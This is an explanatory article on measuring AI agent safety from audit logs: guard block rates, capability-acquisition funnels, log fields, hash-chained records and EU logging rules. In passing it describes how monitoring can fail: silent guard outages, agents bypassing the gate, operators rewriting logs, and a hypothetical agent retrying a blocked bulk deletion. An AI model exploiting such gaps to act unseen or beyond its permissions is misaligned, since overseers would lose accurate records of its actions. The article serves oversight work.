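# Safety indicators for autonomous AI agents, from audit logs: capability acquisition, rejections, revocations and guard blocks

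## What is being measured, and why counts need interpretation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions that act on other systems, for instance by querying a database or sending an email. Definitions of "agent" differ in emphasis. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" alongside a definition from Anthropic that emphasizes a language model directing its own tool use. Tool calls are useful for measuring safety because software can record each one.

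*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks an agent's working cycle into steps. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant memories and proposes an action. A checking component validates the proposal before a tool carries it out and changes something outside the agent. So the language model only requests actions, and other software determines whether they happen. The audit log records these requests and actions in time order, along with the decisions that software or people made about them. Safety indicators are numbers that a team computes from the log, such as the number of access requests rejected last month or the number of actions blocked.

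Agents can also gain new tools while they run. Some build their own. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that update their own memory, tool definitions or skill libraries from experience, so their earlier work changes what they can do later. Other agents ask for access, such as a password. Both are ways of acquiring a capability, which here means anything that widens what an agent can do: a tool, skill, credential, permission, account or sub-agent (an agent that works under it). Elsewhere in the AI literature, including in Lassiter and Bent's survey, "capability" often means how well a system performs on benchmarks. That meaning is of little use for logs, where the aim is to count things the agent holds.

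### One connector, from request to withdrawal

Suppose a company runs an operations agent, and someone files a ticket because some customers' orders appear twice. The agent has no access to the orders database, so it requests a capability, in this case a database connector, which is software that would let it read and change the records.

The request goes to a gate, where software or a person accepts or refuses requests for capabilities or permissions. In this case, a reviewer approves it. If she had refused, the log would contain a rejection, and the agent would have had to manage without the connector or ask again. After she approves it, the agent still can't use the connector until somebody issues the credential and loads the tool. Activation is the moment when the agent can first use what the reviewer approved. Some approved requests never reach activation, so the path from proposal to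 use resembles a funnel.

With the connector active, the agent finds the doubled orders and tries to delete a batch of them. A guard, an automatic check that can stop an action before it takes effect, matches the call to a rule on bulk deletion and stops it, which counts as one guard block. The database has not changed, but the log now contains the attempted call and the guard's decision. The reviewer at the gate decided once whether the agent could have the connector, whereas the guard checks the calls the agent makes with it.

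Later an operator revokes the connector. A revocation is the deliberate withdrawal of an active capability. If the credential had instead lapsed on a preset date, the log would show an expiry, which doesn't reflect anyone's judgement about the agent at that moment.

These entries have more than one possible explanation. If the orders were duplicates and company policy let the agent delete them, the block was a false alarm, meaning that the guard stopped something harmless and permitted. If the batch included live orders, the block protected them, and letting the deletion through would have been a miss. The operator may have withdrawn the connector because they were worried, or because the ticket was closed and the agent no longer needed it. The log looks the same in each case unless someone recorded a reason.

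### What the agent can do, may do and does

The connector also shows the difference between an agent's ability, permission and behavior, which people often confuse. Once the connector is active, the agent is *able* to delete orders because the credential works for deletion. Whether it is *permitted* to delete them depends on the company's policy, which might cover only reading and single corrections. What the agent *does* is make particular calls, and it may go for weeks without using half of its capabilities.

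Agents can often do things they are not permitted to do. Xu notes that companies must enforce approvals and separation of duties even when an agent could get round them by using another tool. An agent may also have permission for something it cannot yet do, as when a reviewer has approved a connector that nobody has switched on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a related distinction in the tenets for agent identity it published in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try.

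A guard block records an action that the agent attempted but was stopped from completing. Counting these attempts together with completed actions overstates what the agent did, while excluding them understates what it was disposed to do.

Experimenters can separately measure what an agent is able to do, what it is permitted to do and what it does. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) uses three rates that roughly match these. The first measures exposure, as the share of high-risk tools not justified by a task that the agent can still see. The second measures authority, as the share of attack or mismatch tasks in which the system accepts a course of action that conflicts with the user's intent. An accepted draft counts even if it leads to no action. The third, the unsafe execution rate, is the share of those same tasks in which an unsafe action succeeds. A system could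 score badly on exposure while executing nothing unsafe. All three rates depend on knowing which tools a task justifies and which tasks are attacks, and production logs don't come with those labels.

Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from the authority of the stored thing to influence a later action. An agent might legitimately save a note on how it cleaned up duplicate orders, but that does not mean it may use the note as an instruction the next time it has a working database connector. A log entry that reads "skill saved" does not show whether such use is permitted.

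### Activity and outcome

Rejections, revocations and guard blocks are activity indicators, which count interventions. Outcome indicators count harm, such as lost records, leaked data or unauthorised payments. In the invented case, the activity indicators show one block and one revocation, and the outcome indicators show no harm.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published official definitions of some outcomes in voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures set by its operator. They define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident, even though one was imminent or could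 reasonably have been foreseen.

The blocked deletion is probably not a near-miss if the batch held only duplicates. The word "uninstructed" complicates the classification further, because the agencies treat an action as instructed when an adversary prompted it, for example through text planted in a document that the agent reads. To classify even one block, somebody has to find out what would have happened without the guard and why the agent made the attempt, and a tally of blocks includes neither fact.

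Teams watch activity anyway because serious harm from any one agent should be rare, so a chart of harms may show zero for months whether the agent is safe or the team has just been lucky. Harm also surfaces late. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) gives examples in which 72 days, 84 days and about four months passed before a harm was found or reported. This is an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security vendor, who picked cases to make a point, so the figures illustrate the lag but do not estimate a typical one. Still, a team that waited for outcomes could run a badly configured agent for months before learning of the problem.

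Interventions are common by comparison, and they are logged immediately. *Springdrift* (2026) reports on a single deployment of a persistent agent, whose safety checks made 4,835 evaluations over 19 operating days. Of these, 1,208 ended in rejection and 594 in modification.

More blocks could reflect a more dangerous agent or a better guard, and fewer blocks could reflect a better-behaved agent or a hole in the guard. A block also doesn't show that the underlying problem is gone. If the operations agent has saved its bulk deletion as a routine, it may well try again after being blocked. Chen and colleagues point out that evaluations that score immediate blocking cannot distinguish stopping an event from repairing its cause unless they also track the agent's stored state afterwards.

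### Three sources of every count

The main difficulty with intervention counts is that the agent, the control and the workload produce them jointly. For the blocked deletion to appear in the log, a ticket had to create an occasion for deleting orders, the agent had to attempt it, and the guard had to stop the attempt. Let $n$ be the number of occasions on which the work makes a bulk deletion possible, $a$ the share of those occasions on which the agent tries one, and $g$ the share of attempts that the guard stops. The expected number of blocks is

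$$B = n \times a \times g.$$

Doubling any of the three doubles $B$. A busy month of clean-up tickets raises $n$, a new model version that deletes more readily raises $a$, and an engineer who widens the guard's rule raises $g$. A chart of monthly blocks cannot show which of them changed, because it plots one number that depends on three unknowns. The factors can also change without changing $B$. If the agent becomes twice as likely to attempt a deletion while a faulty update halves the share of attempts that the guard catches, $B$ stays the same but more deletions get through.

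The number of rejections likewise depends on what the tasks require, how readily the agent requests capabilities and how strict the reviewers are. The number of revocations depends on how many capabilities the agent holds, whether it has given cause for concern and how often someone removes capabilities it no longer needs.

The number of guard blocks can depend heavily on the guard itself. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber runs in front of customer-facing agents. On the paper's benchmark, a generic guard built on a language model detected 57.3% of out-of-domain items, and Uber's detected 93.5%. Replacing the generic guard with Uber's would raise the number of detections on that material by about 63%, with no change in the users or the agent. Uber's guard screens users' requests and agents' answers, not tool calls, but the same arithmetic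 applies to guards that inspect tool calls. Each agent's owner also chooses whether an out-of-domain request counts as a violation. Pal and colleagues caution that the allow and block rates they see in production are not estimates of how often the guard errs.

*Springdrift* reports that its checks modified or rejected 37% of what they evaluated, and attributes this high rate to development work. The developers were tuning thresholds and testing several model providers, and the output check was running in a fuller mode than the later design called for. The thresholds and mode are settings of the checks, but switching providers may also have changed the agent's behavior. The 37% figure doesn't show how much of the rate came from the checks and how much from the agent.

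The formula also treats the three factors as independent, but they are not, because agents respond to refusals. In *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), every rejection includes a machine-readable reason and, where possible, a repair hint, because a bare refusal gives the planning agent little guidance and can lead to repeated unsuccessful submissions. If so, one unmet need can produce several rejections, and a team could lower its rejection count by writing better error messages.

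### The nearest common ground

A repeated search of research papers, news and the open web found no standard set of indicators for capability requests, rejections, revocations and guard blocks. The search was small and did not cover the catalogues of ISO, the IEEE or industry bodies, so a draft standard may exist there.

The wider field of AI monitoring also lacks trusted guidelines or standards for its methods, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three NIST workshops and 87 papers. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." This is partly because useful metrics depend on how a system is used, which makes common tools hard to build. The workshops took place in spring 2025, but papers from 2026 still tend to define their own measures. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're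 Reliable* (2026) argues that monitoring practice has not kept pace with deployment. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) defines three metrics for its case studies, calls them proxies with known limits and warns against reading them as recommendations.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) proposes indicators close to what an audit log can supply. They include the median time to revoke an agent's credentials after its retirement or a change of scope, the share of tool calls with a recorded decision and policy version, and the rate of agent-related incidents. Recording the policy version is simple and useful because it lets an analyst see when the control changed.

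The most general measures are two rates in Xu's survey, which Lassiter and Bent repeat in theirs. For $N$ tasks, let $q_i$ be 1 if task $i$ involved a policy violation and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be 1 if a supervisor had to step in. Then

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i, \qquad \text{intervention rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i.$$

Xu also divides total interventions by total steps, so that long tasks do not look worse just because they have more steps. Lassiter and Bent add a measure of risk from Rabanser and colleagues, which multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations. A medium violation has a severity of 0.5 and a high one has a severity of 1, so medium violations in two tasks out of a hundred score the same as a high violation in one. Some teams would not treat these as equal, particularly where the high violation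 is irreversible.

Xu defines these rates over benchmark tasks. Giving two agents the same tasks fixes the workload, which removes one of the three sources of confusion. The workload is not fixed when a company computes the same rates from its June and July logs, because the tickets differ from month to month. The definitions also leave room for disagreement over the connector. Xu counts manual approval as an intervention, alongside correction and rollback, so the reviewer's routine approval would count as one even if the agent then did nothing but read. Xu's phrase for one kind of violation, "unsafe tool actions", also leaves unclear whether a deletion that the guard stopped is a violation or a success for the guard.

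## Turning an audit log into a rate

A rate divides the number of events by the opportunity for them to happen, so an audit log has to record both. A log that stores only blocks leaves out the opportunity. Traditional security logs have a different gap. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, points out that they mostly show what happened on a machine, such as a process starting or a file changing, so security staff have to work out why the agent did it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also log users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections that a proxy allowed or denied. The company uses these logs partly to see how often the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, blocks an action or asks for approval.

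### The fields of a record

Eleven fields cover most of what a team needs to count.

| Field | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A stable identity, plus that of any agent directing it | Assigning events to the right agent |
| Session | One continuous run of the agent | Counting affected sessions |
| Task | The ticket or user request | Comparing similar work |
| Capability and version | The tool, skill or credential involved | Noticing when a tool changes under the same name |
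| Requested action | The call and its target, or the access requested | Separating reads from deletions |
| Decision | Allowed, refused or another outcome | Counting refusals |
| Decider | The guard, other software or a named person | Comparing reviewers and guards |
| Reason code | A label from a fixed list | Separating policy refusals from faults |
| Policy version | The rules in force | Finding changes in the control |
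| Time | When the request, decision and effect each occurred | Measuring delays |
| Link | An identifier that all entries about one request share | Joining request, decision and effect |

The agent field is hard to fill correctly. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a control system that their company, Aurite AI, runs in a few private pilots. They warn that when an agent acts with a person's credential, nobody can separate its actions from that person's in any later log. A log can also split one agent into two. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes an open-source governance layer that may receive one agent's events under two names, the one its owner registered and the one in its telemetry. Unless the software maps both names to one identity, it divides the agent's events between two misleading rates. It also tags a sub-agent's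 violations with the agent that assigned its work, because a coordinating agent could otherwise appear to have no violations while its sub-agents broke the rules.

Linking each approval to its result matters because an approved action may never run. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes separate log entries for the request, decision and result of every irreversible action, all with the same identifier. If the target file vanishes between the approval and the call, the log contains an approval followed by an error, and an analyst won't count the approval as a completed action.

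Five hypothetical calls by the operations agent show how the log entries combine. All five come from the same session and ticket, use version 1 of the orders connector and fall under version 3 of the guard's policy. The guard makes every decision. Each row joins the entries that share a link.

| Link | Time | Requested action | Decision | Reason code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 10:02 | Delete order 5521 | Allowed | Within limit | Executed |
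| c2 | 10:04 | Delete 40 orders | Blocked | Bulk deletion | None |
| c3 | 10:06 | Correct order 5530 | Allowed | Within limit | Tool error |
| c4 | 10:09 | Correct order 5544 | None (timeout) | Guard did not answer | None |
| c5 | 10:12 | Delete order 5547 | Allowed | Within limit | Executed |

The guard reached a decision on four calls and blocked one of them, so the block rate is 1/4, or 25%. Counting the timeout as a block would give 2/5, or 40%. Counting it only in the denominator would give 1/5, or 20%. Five calls are far too few to judge the agent by, but the choice of how to count timeouts also affects a rate calculated from a month of data.

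### Refusals, timeouts, errors and open requests

A denial means a gate or guard applied its rules and refused, while a timeout means it gave no answer. Codex can send requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a separate reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that Codex reports timeouts separately from explicit denials. The main agent receives a notice that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

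Other designs merge the two. In Metere's scheme the decision can only be "approve" or "deny", and if the system asks a person who doesn't reply in time, it defaults to "deny". This default is sensible for safety, but the decision field then doesn't distinguish a reviewer who didn't reply from one who refused. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses every request when its policy service is unreachable, so an outage produces a burst of denials across all the agents it governs. They accept this because a control that lets everything through during a fault works only when nothing is wrong. For measurement, the reason code has to separate such denials from policy refusals, or a server outage will look like a problem with the agent.

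Tool errors need their own category because the guard allowed the call. Counting a database failure as a block would overstate how many calls the guard stopped. A call that returns an error may also have taken effect. If the connection drops after the database deletes an order but before it confirms the deletion, the agent receives an error even though the order was deleted.

Pending requests have no outcome yet. Suppose the agent requests a credential on 30 June and the reviewer approves it on 2 July. If the team's query counts every request without an approval as a refusal, the June refusal figure will fall when the team reruns the query later in July. The team can avoid this by reporting pending requests separately and setting a date for closing the month's figures.

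Some controls have responses between allowing and blocking an action. Quadri's gate can redact part of an action, throttle it or flag it for human review, and it logs each verdict. A redacted email still goes out, so adding redactions to blocks would overstate how many actions the guard stopped. Springdrift's 37% included modifications as well as rejections, and rejections alone were 25% of its evaluations.

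### The rules and definitions in force

Oswal and Cadeddu let each customer define its own action types, since no vendor can list in advance everything an agent will attempt. An action's name can then change meaning over time, so they never overwrite a definition. Each edit creates a new version, and every record points to the version that governed it.

Suppose the operations agent's guard treats deleting more than 20 orders as a bulk deletion, and an engineer lowers the threshold to 10. Deletions of 15 orders now appear as blocks, although the agent is behaving as before. With the guard's version in each record, an analyst can split the data at the change. If the requests include the number of orders, the analyst can also apply the old rule to the new requests and count the blocks it would have produced.

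Capabilities also need versions, because an agent may rewrite a saved skill and keep its name. Metere treats any attempt to alter a loaded skill as an action that needs approval. The log keeps a hash (a short fingerprint) of the skill's content before and after the change, and records the attempt even if the reviewer refuses it.

A tool's description also matters, because the model reads it when choosing what to call. Oswal and Cadeddu note that editing a description can change an agent's behavior without any change to code or package versions. Their records do not yet include the model, the tool descriptions or the versions of the agent's software dependencies. Quadri's system hashes an agent's definition, including its prompt, model and tools, to detect unreviewed edits. A team that stored this hash with the agent's identity could easily see when a jump in blocks coincided with a model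 upgrade.

### June's data, and what to divide by

The operations agent's log for June gives these totals, all of them invented.

| Invented June data | Number |
|---|---:|
| Sessions | 4,000 |
| Tool calls | 100,000 |
| Guarded calls, which the guard either allowed or blocked | 5,000 |
| Guard blocks | 150 |
| Sessions with at least one block | 100 |
| Capability submissions | 260 |
| Distinct capability proposals | 200 |

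To turn the 150 blocks into a rate, the team has to choose an exposure, which is the amount of opportunity it divides by. Three choices are reasonable:

$$\frac{150}{100{,}000} = 0.15\%, \qquad \frac{150}{5{,}000} = 3\%, \qquad \frac{100}{4{,}000} = 2.5\%.$$

The 0.15% is the share of all tool calls that the guard stopped, so it measures how much the guard interrupts the agent's activity. It is a poor measure of the agent's behavior because 95,000 of the calls never went through the guard. If the agent had made another 100,000 harmless reads in June, the rate would have halved to 0.075% with the same 150 blocks.

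Dividing by guarded calls gives 3%, the share of examined calls that the guard blocked. This rate would be the most useful of the three for tracking the agent's behavior, since the guard could have blocked any call in the denominator. But it also depends on which calls the team sends to the guard. For example, Codex's reviewer examines only requests to cross a boundary, and OpenAI advises users who see too many mundane reviews to adjust the boundary so that routine safe work no longer needs review. This is good advice, but following it removes harmless calls from the denominator. If 2,000 harmless calls stopped going through the invented agent's guard, the block rate would rise from 3% to 5% even though the agent had done nothing differently. A change in the guard's scope should therefore create a new policy version, just as a change in its rules does.

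The 2.5% measures how widespread the problem is, as the share of sessions that contained a block. It counts a session with one block the same as a session with fifty. June's blocks could have come from 50 sessions with one block each and 50 with two, or from 99 sessions with one block each and one session with 51. The second pattern suggests that the agent got stuck once, which calls for a different response. Session length also affects the share, because a longer session has more chances for a block. Dividing the 150 blocks by the 4,000 sessions gives 3.75 blocks per 100 sessions, which is a valid average but is easily mistaken for the share of sessions affected.

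The same issue applies to the capability figures. The agent made 260 submissions for 200 distinct proposals, so 60 were repeats, and the rejection rate per submission can differ from the rate per proposal. For revocations, the number of days that capabilities were active is often a better denominator, since an operator has little time to withdraw a capability that the agent holds for an hour.

### Missing and duplicate records

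Lost records distort a rate least when the numerator and denominator come from the same source. If the guard's log failed on three of June's thirty days and activity was even across the month, the team would find about 135 blocks among 4,500 guarded calls, which is still 3%. If it took the total number of tool calls from a separate, intact log, it would calculate 0.135% instead of 0.15%. A shared source doesn't prevent distortion if the losses are uneven, for example if the log drops entries during the bursts of activity that produce most of the blocks.

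A total failure can be harder to notice than a partial one, because a disconnected component reports no problems. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a component meant to verify their records checked nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready", since that status depended on the absence of reported problems. Similarly, a month with zero blocks could mean that the agent attempted nothing forbidden or that the guard wasn't working. One remedy is to send the guard a forbidden test call every day and confirm that a block appears in the log. These test records need a label so that analysts can exclude them from the rate. Quadri's software writes findings from simulated attacks into the same chain of evidence as production events, where an unlabeled test campaign could look like a surge in misconduct.

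Logging software may record one event twice after a network fault, and the analyst should delete the duplicate. An agent may also try the same thing twice, in which case both attempts are real. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of an action that the reviewer denied. The reviewer examines the retry and may deny it again, so one intended action produces two decisions. A unique identifier for each event shows which entries are copies, and the link field should connect a retry to the original request.

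Some systems merge repeated attempts. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any action that nobody has defined and keeps one row per organization and action type, however many times the agent tries. They chose this design so that an agent in a retry loop couldn't fill the table. The table works well for finding missing definitions, but a row may represent one attempt or ten thousand. To calculate a block rate, an analyst would have to count attempts in the system's separate ledger of decisions.

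### Tampering and actions outside the log

To make edits detectable, many designs chain their records together with hashes. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th record and $H$ is a hash function, the system stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing one record changes its hash and every later one, so somebody who quietly deletes an embarrassing block breaks the chain from that point on.

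This protection doesn't stop a person who controls both the database and the signing key from rewriting the records and computing a new, valid chain. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that only someone with an earlier export could then detect the rewrite, which is a good reason to give regular copies to a party outside the team. Quadri lists a compromised operator who alters old records among the threats that KYA detects, but also assumes a trusted operator who holds the secret key, and these positions are hard to reconcile if the compromised operator has that key. An export can also leave out records even if all the records in it are authentic. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore mark each export as complete or incomplete. If the software can't determine which it is, it has to mark the export as incomplete, which their first version got wrong.

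A chain cannot protect a record that the system never wrote. Agents that bypass the control system do not appear in its log, and neither do agents unknown to the security team. Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing the agents found in code, in running deployments and in issued credentials. The most worrying mismatch is a working credential that matches no known code. They have written the scanning software, but nothing in their running system uses it yet.

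For agents that appear in the log, the best completeness check compares the log with what happened in the target systems. Metere gives an exact version. Let $D$ be the changes observed in the target system during a run, and $S$ the actions that the audit log lists as approved and successfully executed. Both record each operation's type and target, including repeats, and the log passes if $D = S$. A change in $D$ with no match in $S$ suggests that something bypassed the gate. An entry in $S$ with no match in $D$ means the logged action never took effect, because somebody forged the entry or the action failed silently. An action that hit the wrong target produces a mismatch on both sides.

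For the five invented calls, the orders database's own log should contain only the deletions c1 and c5. If it also contains the correction from c3, that change went through even though the tool returned an error.

Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs, some clean and some with a deliberate fault, and it made no mistakes. The faults were of the same four kinds that the check catches by definition, so the test shows that the implementation works, but not how often real logs don't match real systems. Metere also notes that the check ignores content, so writing the wrong amount to the right order passes, and that it cannot detect an agent that only reads data and leaks it.

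Metere finds the changes by comparing the target system before and after a run. This method attributes other people's changes to the agent and misses any change the agent made and then reversed. The target system's transaction log avoids both problems if the agent has its own credential. Harm that appears in neither the audit log nor the transaction log has to be identified from other sources, such as incident reports.

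### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer (the organization using it) monitor its operation. An agent that acquires a new capability might in some cases count as substantially modified, though Article 12 does not address this.

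The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the results. The article does not mention reason codes, policy versions or links between requests and effects for other high-risk systems, so a company might comply with a log that can't be used to calculate a block rate. The invented operations agent, which corrects duplicate orders, would probably not count as high-risk.

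According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union used Regulation 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, to postpone the high-risk rules, citing delays in technical standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes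 significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

Keeping logs for only six months also limits measurement, because a team that deletes its June records at the end of December cannot compare them with records from the following June.

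## From proposal to use: the capability acquisition funnel

When the log entries for a capability are linked, a team can follow it from the agent's request to its first use. The acquisition funnel is the series of stages along this path, with the number of capabilities that reach each one. An agent can obtain a capability, such as a credential, from an outside provider, or develop one, such as a skill, from its own work. The two kinds follow different routes, and there is a published design for each.

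### Obtaining a resource

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that controls how an agent obtains computing power, credentials, accounts and other agents. In one example, a task may spend twenty dollars on a single isolated cloud computer with read-only access. Acquiring it takes six steps.

1. **Propose.** The software checks the request against limits signed in advance for the task, such as which providers and purposes it allows. A request that passes receives a permit to acquire the resource, which does not include permission to use it.
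2. **Reserve.** The software sets aside the money or quota.
3. **Dispatch.** It saves the order and sends it to the provider. If the system crashes, it can repeat the saved order without placing a second one.
4. **Quarantine.** Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
5. **Resolve.** The software queries the provider about what the resource can actually do, including its roles, its network access and whether the agent could pass the credential on. It does not rely on the product description.
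6. **Activate.** The software makes a new decision, based on the resource's actual powers and on what the agent already holds. If it accepts, the agent receives a handle, which is a reference that lets it use the resource through an intermediary without seeing the raw credential.

The last three steps exist because a successful purchase doesn't establish what the agent has gained. Suppose the price, payment and delivery receipt for the read-only computer are all correct, but the provider delivers it with an administrator credential. The transaction records would look the same if the delivery had been correct. Zhu and Wang prove that when an acceptable delivery and an unacceptable one leave identical transaction records, no rule based only on those records can judge both correctly. The software has to inspect the delivery or have a reliable upper limit on what the provider could have delivered.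 Some cloud platforms already partly separate obtaining a resource from gaining authority through it. Amazon's, for example, requires one permission to launch a machine and another to give the machine a particular role.

Spending is a poor measure of capability for other reasons too. An agent could use four aliases to enroll four free workers when its task allows only one. A refund can restore the budget while the purchased credential keeps working. Zhu and Wang therefore store payment, delivery and authority status separately, so a record can show that a resource was paid for and delivered but refused activation, or refunded but still active. For the funnel, only the authority status shows whether a capability is active. Activation time is when the software releases the handle.

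The evidence for this design comes from constructed tests. Zhu and Wang wrote 60 sequences of events covering five kinds of resource, and their software accepted all 20 harmless sequences and refused all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, including one that looked only at the price, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang designed the unsafe sequences to pass those simpler checks, so the result shows that the gap can exist but not how often it does. A further 18 cases connected parts of two real coding agents to containers on a local machine. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized start. No language model chose the actions in these cases, and none of the tests used production traffic, so a company can't use them to estimate how many of its own purchases would return more access than it approved.

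### Learning a skill

In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Zep AI, that turns an agent's past work into skills. Here a skill is a written procedure that sets out when to use it, what steps to take and when to stop. The company calls the service's five stages capture, compile, curate, admit and serve.

During capture, the service records each attempt at a task, its outcome and the strength of the evidence for that outcome. An agent's own report of success is weak evidence, while a result from a registered test suite or an authorized person is strong. Only successes with strong evidence can support a new skill.

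In the compile stage, a language model drafts a new skill or a change to an existing one and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary code checks the citations. A scanner looks for private data and for instructions that entered through a tool's output. A second model role, the curator, then judges whether the evidence supports each claim and compares the draft with the skills the agent already has.

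Admission involves another scan and a policy check. By default, the service admits every candidate that passes. A company can instead require a person to approve all skills, or only those that use selected tools. Once admitted, a skill appears in the agent's searches.

When the agent searches for skills, it first sees short descriptions and then opens selected skills in full. The software around the agent records use separately because, as Chalef and colleagues point out, retrieving a skill is not evidence of using it. Counting search results as use would overstate the final conversion rate.

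### One funnel for both

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers and divides the life of a skill into eight stages, from gathering evidence to governance. Many of these cover what happens after the agent acquires the skill. Five stages are enough for counting acquisitions, and both designs fit them reasonably well.

| Funnel stage | Acquired resource | Learned skill |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent submits a request | A model drafts a skill from recorded attempts |
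| Passed automatic checks | The propose and reserve steps succeed | The scanners and the curator accept the draft |
| Approved | No separate decision, because the limits are signed in advance | The admission policy or a person accepts the skill |
| Activated | Dispatch, quarantine, resolve and activate all succeed | The skill becomes searchable |
| Used | The first action through the handle takes effect | The software records the first use in a task |

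The funnel fits these designs imperfectly, which affects the conversion rates. In the resource design, every request that passes the automatic checks is already approved, so the conversion from passing the checks to approval is always 100%. In the skill design, approval makes the skill available at once, so the conversion from approval to activation is close to 100%. If an agent began learning more skills and buying fewer resources, its overall activation rate could rise even if neither process changed. A team should therefore compute the funnel separately for each type of capability.

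It also needs a rule for what counts as one item. A single order may return several resources, each needing its own activation decision, and several skill drafts may merge into one skill. Retries should not count as new items. Zhu and Wang give every retry the same identifier as the original order, and Chalef and colleagues count a failed attempt and its successful retry as one piece of support for a skill.

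A ratio of counts in different units can look like a conversion rate when it isn't one. In one experiment, the Zep service produced 22 skills from 204 recorded attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation. The ratio is about 11%, but it doesn't measure how strict the service is, because many attempts can contribute to one skill and the published results don't include how many drafts each stage rejected.

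### June's conversion rates

Let $N_k$ be the number of distinct proposals that reach stage $k$. The conversion rate $c_k$ is the share that goes on to the next stage, and the end-to-end rate $E_{i \to j}$ covers everything between two chosen stages:

$$c_k = \frac{N_{k+1}}{N_k}, \qquad E_{i \to j} = \frac{N_j}{N_i} = c_i \times c_{i+1} \times \cdots \times c_{j-1}.$$

The operations agent made 200 distinct proposals in June. The table follows them to the end of the month, and all of its numbers are invented.

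| Invented June data | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distinct proposals | 200 | |
| Passed automatic checks | 150 | 75% |
| Approved | 120 | 80% |
| Activated | 110 | 91.7% |
| Used by 30 June | 66 | 60% |

From proposal to activation, the end-to-end rate is 110/200, or 55%. From proposal to use, it is 66/200, or 33%.

The separate rates show where proposals drop out, but each depends on which proposals passed the previous stage. Suppose an engineer loosened the automatic checks so that 160 of the same proposals passed instead of 150, and the reviewers approved the same 120 as before and refused the ten weak additions. Their decisions on the original 150 would be unchanged, but their approval rate would fall from 80% to 75%, which might look like stricter reviewing. The end-to-end rate would stay at 55%.

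The log's timestamps also give the time between stages, which a team can summarize with a median. The median wait for approval includes only approved requests. If reviewers approve easy requests the same day and leave difficult ones in the queue, the median will look short while the queue grows, so the team should report the number and age of pending requests alongside it. The team also has to calculate the median time from proposal to use directly, because the medians for separate stages generally don't add up to it.

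Most of the wait before activation is likely to come from people and providers. In Zhu and Wang's timing tests, the software took a median of about two milliseconds to process a complete sequence, excluding storage, networks and the provider's own work. Chalef and colleagues made automatic approval the default so that an agent could use a new skill on its next run, whereas manual approval would delay each skill until a person had reviewed it. Switching from manual to automatic approval could therefore sharply reduce the time to activation, but it would remove a human check.

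### Why proposals drop out

A conversion rate shows how many items a stage lost but not why. The Zep service records the final outcome of every proposal as an admission, a scanner rejection, a curator rejection, a rejection by a person, a failed evaluation or a failed model call. These outcomes call for different responses. A scanner rejection may mean that a draft contained a customer's name or an instruction from a malicious document, and a curator rejection means that the evidence didn't support the draft. A failed evaluation means that the candidate failed a test the company ran in its own environment. A failed model call is a technical fault and provides no evidence about the proposal's quality.

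In the invented June data, 150 of 200 proposals passed the automatic checks, or 75%. If 20 of the 50 that didn't pass had been failed model calls, excluding them, as with the guard's timeouts, would raise the pass rate to 150/180, or 83%.

Even an accurate rejection reason can be applied to the wrong change. The Zep service groups the related changes from one run and admits all of them or none, so that an approval can't leave out a related conflict. One failed evaluation therefore rejects the whole group, including any sound changes, so a team would need to record which change failed.

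The service gives the drafting model a short history of earlier decisions, which can help it avoid proposing a change that was rejected before. The number of proposals may fall as a result. Fewer rejected drafts could mean that the drafts are better, or that they are better suited to passing the checks, and the counts alone don't show which.

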